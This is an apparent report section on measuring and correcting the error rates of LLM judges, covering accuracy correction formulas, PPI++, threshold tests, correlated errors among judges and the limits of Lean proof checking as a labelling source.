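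### Checking the judge's reasons

If the judge explains its verdicts, an expert can mark the real error in each wrong answer before reading the explanation, then record whether the explanation names that error. A judge that often rejects wrong answers because of irrelevant features may accept wrong answers that lack those features. For a rejected correct answer, the expert can note whether the judge objected to a valid step, made its own mistake in solving the question or didn't recognise the method.

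When a judge rejects a wrong answer, testers can also check whether the real error caused the verdict by repairing only that error and resubmitting the answer. If the judge still rejects it, the error wasn't the only reason for the first rejection, regardless of the judge's explanation. This works best when testers can repair the error without rewriting the rest of the argument.

### Correcting the accuracy that a judge reports

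Many evaluations report the share of a generator's answers that a judge accepts as if it were the generator's accuracy. If a is the true accuracy and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, the accepted share is

accepted share = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Solving for a gives

a = (accepted share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. If a judge accepts 70% of answers and has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the corrected accuracy is (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 67%.

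The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With the same error rates, a generator with a true accuracy of 20% would score 42%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87%. The score equals the true accuracy only at 75%. Differences in score are also smaller than differences in true accuracy, so a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6.

Uncertainty about the judge's error rates carries over to the corrected accuracy. If the FPR of 0.3 comes from 100 independent wrong answers, its interval is 0.21 to 0.39. The low end gives a corrected accuracy of 71% and the high end gives 61%. With the wider interval for 25 questions, the corrected accuracy ranges from 73% to 56%.

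The TPR and the accepted share are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where p is the accepted share of n judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and correct answers. If the judge scores 1,000 answers and testers label 100 of each kind, the interval is about 57% to 76%. If the judge scored an unlimited number, it would still be about 58% to 75%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

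The formula also gives the most useful mix of answers to label. At a true accuracy of 67%, the best mix for this judge is about 43% wrong answers and 57% correct ones. At 20%, it is 86% wrong and 14% correct. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to plan the rest.

Too few labels of one kind can make the correction useless. In the recommendation study, one of the judge's rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

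The variance formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the answers come in groups, a bootstrap can resample the groups and the judge's error rates together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar items in different reviews of the same papers, did this by drawing whole papers with replacement and redrawing the judge's two error rates each time.

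Even a perfect correction applies only to the average. It can't identify which accepted answers are wrong, and it leaves every inversion in place.

### Why the rates may not transfer to another generator

The correction still works if the labelled answers and the evaluated answers differ in accuracy, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Lee and colleagues present this as an advantage, because testers could then measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many generators. But the rates can change with the generator, as they did for Qwen2.5-72B in *Variation in Verification*.

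That judge accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, and Qwen3-32B is right half the time. It then accepts 86.5% of Qwen3-32B's answers. Correcting that share with the rates measured on Llama's answers gives an estimated accuracy of 94% instead of 50%. Qwen3-32B's own rates give the correct 50%, but each one-point error in the accepted share then moves the estimate by about 14 points.

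Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they came from Qwen than when they came from Gemma.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
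|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared rates made the result worse and put the wrong model clearly ahead. Separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

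PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (accepted share of all answers − accepted share of labelled answers).

For example, suppose 65% of the labelled answers are correct, and the judge accepts 68% of the labelled answers and 70% of all answers. With a weight λ of 0.63, the estimate is 66.3%. The method sets λ to reduce the variance, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method requires labelled answers that are representative of the generator under evaluation.

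PPI++ found the right direction in the biology comparison but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends comparing TPR − FPR between generators before sharing rates, and making weaker claims when TPR − FPR is small for either generator. Shared rates can mislead even when this comparison finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference between generators included zero, but shared rates turned a near tie into a clear lead for Qwen.

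Testers should measure the judge's false positive and false negative rates again whenever the generator changes. A new version of the judge, a different prompt or harder questions can also change these rates. If a generator trains on the judge's scores, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the generator's answers at the start and end of training.

### Testing whether accuracy exceeds a target

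A developer may only need to know whether a generator's accuracy is above some minimum. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The description below uses this report's terms, because the paper calls an answer "positive" when the judge flags it as wrong.

Suppose the target is 60% and the judge has the same rates as before. If the generator's accuracy were exactly 60%, the judge would accept 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of its answers. An accepted share of 70% looks high enough, but the test adds a margin of 1.645 standard errors to limit the chance of wrongly passing a generator to about 5%. The squared standard error is

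s(1 − s)/n + (1 − t)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁,

where t is the target and s is the accepted share expected at the target. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the margin is 4.3 points. The judge must accept 70.3% of the answers, so the generator narrowly fails.

A test that treated the error rates as exactly known would require only 66.8%, so the generator would pass. With 200 labels of each kind, the required share falls to 69.1%, so 70% is enough.

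The paper says it controls wrongful passes with a finite-sample guarantee, but its theorem allows an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow. With very few labels, the chance of passing an inadequate generator could therefore exceed 5%. Choosing the best of several judges on the same labelled answers also invalidates the guarantee unless the test corrects for that selection.

The judge's extra data may not be worth using. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely to pass a good generator than a test on the human labels alone. The condition fails in this example, where the true accuracy is 67%, so testers would do better to ignore the judge if the labelled answers are a random sample. If the judge's two error rates were equal, both would have to be below about 13% for its verdicts to help.

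The researchers tried their method on toxicity classifiers and a safety dataset. It did clearly better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still, though they give less information about the judge's two kinds of error.

### What agreement among judges can show

Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when the judges often make the same mistakes. This matters when labels are scarce, because testers may then rely on agreement instead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

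The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth gives

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

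Some of these errors may come from debatable labels, since people often disagree about such sentences. But the judges together were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Judges with different designs can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with two decision models, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. For one decision model, Perplexity's Decider, they took the 12 errors it was most confident about in each of seven datasets, 84 in all. The median verdict of three language-model judges repeated 73 of these errors. For the other decision model, Jev, it repeated 82 of 84.

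Faulty or debatable labels could explain part of this too. Of the 72 Decider errors that several people had rated, the raters all agreed on only 5. On HealthBench, a medical dataset, physicians had agreed on all 12 of the Decider's sampled errors. The language-model judges repeated the Decider's answer in 16 of 36 verdicts there, compared with about 9 expected if their errors were independent. The judges seem to share errors, but 73 out of 84 probably overstates how often they share clear mistakes.

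Disagreement among judges is more useful for deciding which answers people should label. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed. But an audit of only those items would have missed the errors on unanimous items, which were about a tenth of all errors.

In a better audit, testers label a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. In Kohli's test, the error rate was 9.1% on the 31.9% of items where the judges agreed and 36.9% on the 68.1% where they disagreed, which gives an overall error rate of 0.319 × 9.1% + 0.681 × 36.9% = 28%. Testers can also label more answers in groups where they expect errors, such as very long solutions, as long as they adjust the weights.

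Running a judge again on the same items requires no labels, but it detects only verdicts that change and misses any mistake the judge makes every time. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna ran twice on 82 items and gave the same verdict on 71.

### What a formal proof checker settles

For mathematics, a proof checker can replace some human labels. Lean, a widely used proof language, has a small core program, the kernel, that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works properly, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

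The paper responds to a criticism of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. The critic objected that part of the proof involved a trivially true condition. The paper explains that such a condition may contribute nothing, but it doesn't invalidate a complete proof that the kernel has accepted. Independent checkers also confirmed the proof.

The intended meaning needs a separate check. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The variants overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these counts are not error rates.

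Some faults arise because Lean's arithmetic can differ from ordinary arithmetic. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. Another problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence, but it was easy to prove in Lean that one was, presumably 0. The problem's assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that let at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear successful without a proper kernel check; it has since been fixed.

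A good layout makes it easier for people to check what a formal proof establishes. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts the new definitions and main statements in one file of 170 lines, less than 1% of the project. A tool called comparator confirms that the proved theorem matches the statement in that file, but people still have to read the file. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists what to compare with the original mathematics, including the objects, quantifiers, assumptions and strength of the conclusion.

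When a model translates ordinary answers into formal statements, mistranslations can produce wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it confirmed was wrong.

A formal proof shows that a claim is true, but not that a particular informal argument for it is valid. A model might prove a theorem in its own way even though the solution being judged has a gap. A formal proof can be used to label the argument only if it follows the argument's steps. A failed attempt to formalise an argument is not evidence of an error, because the prover may have been unable to formalise a valid one.

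### What a report on a judge should state

Fiedler and Gupta and Joshi both propose reporting checklists. Together with the steps above, they suggest that a report on a judge should state:

- the standard of correctness, including which errors in an argument count;
- the judge's exact version, prompt, settings and threshold, any reference or rubric it received, and how often it gave no usable verdict;
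- the generators and questions, and how many answers each question had;
- who labelled the answers, whether they saw the verdicts, and how often they agreed;
- both error rates and the within-question AUC, with counts and intervals, separately for each generator and level of difficulty;
- whether any reported accuracy is corrected, and which answers supplied the error rates;
- the results for planted errors, rewordings and alternative methods, and how often the judge's reasons named the real error.
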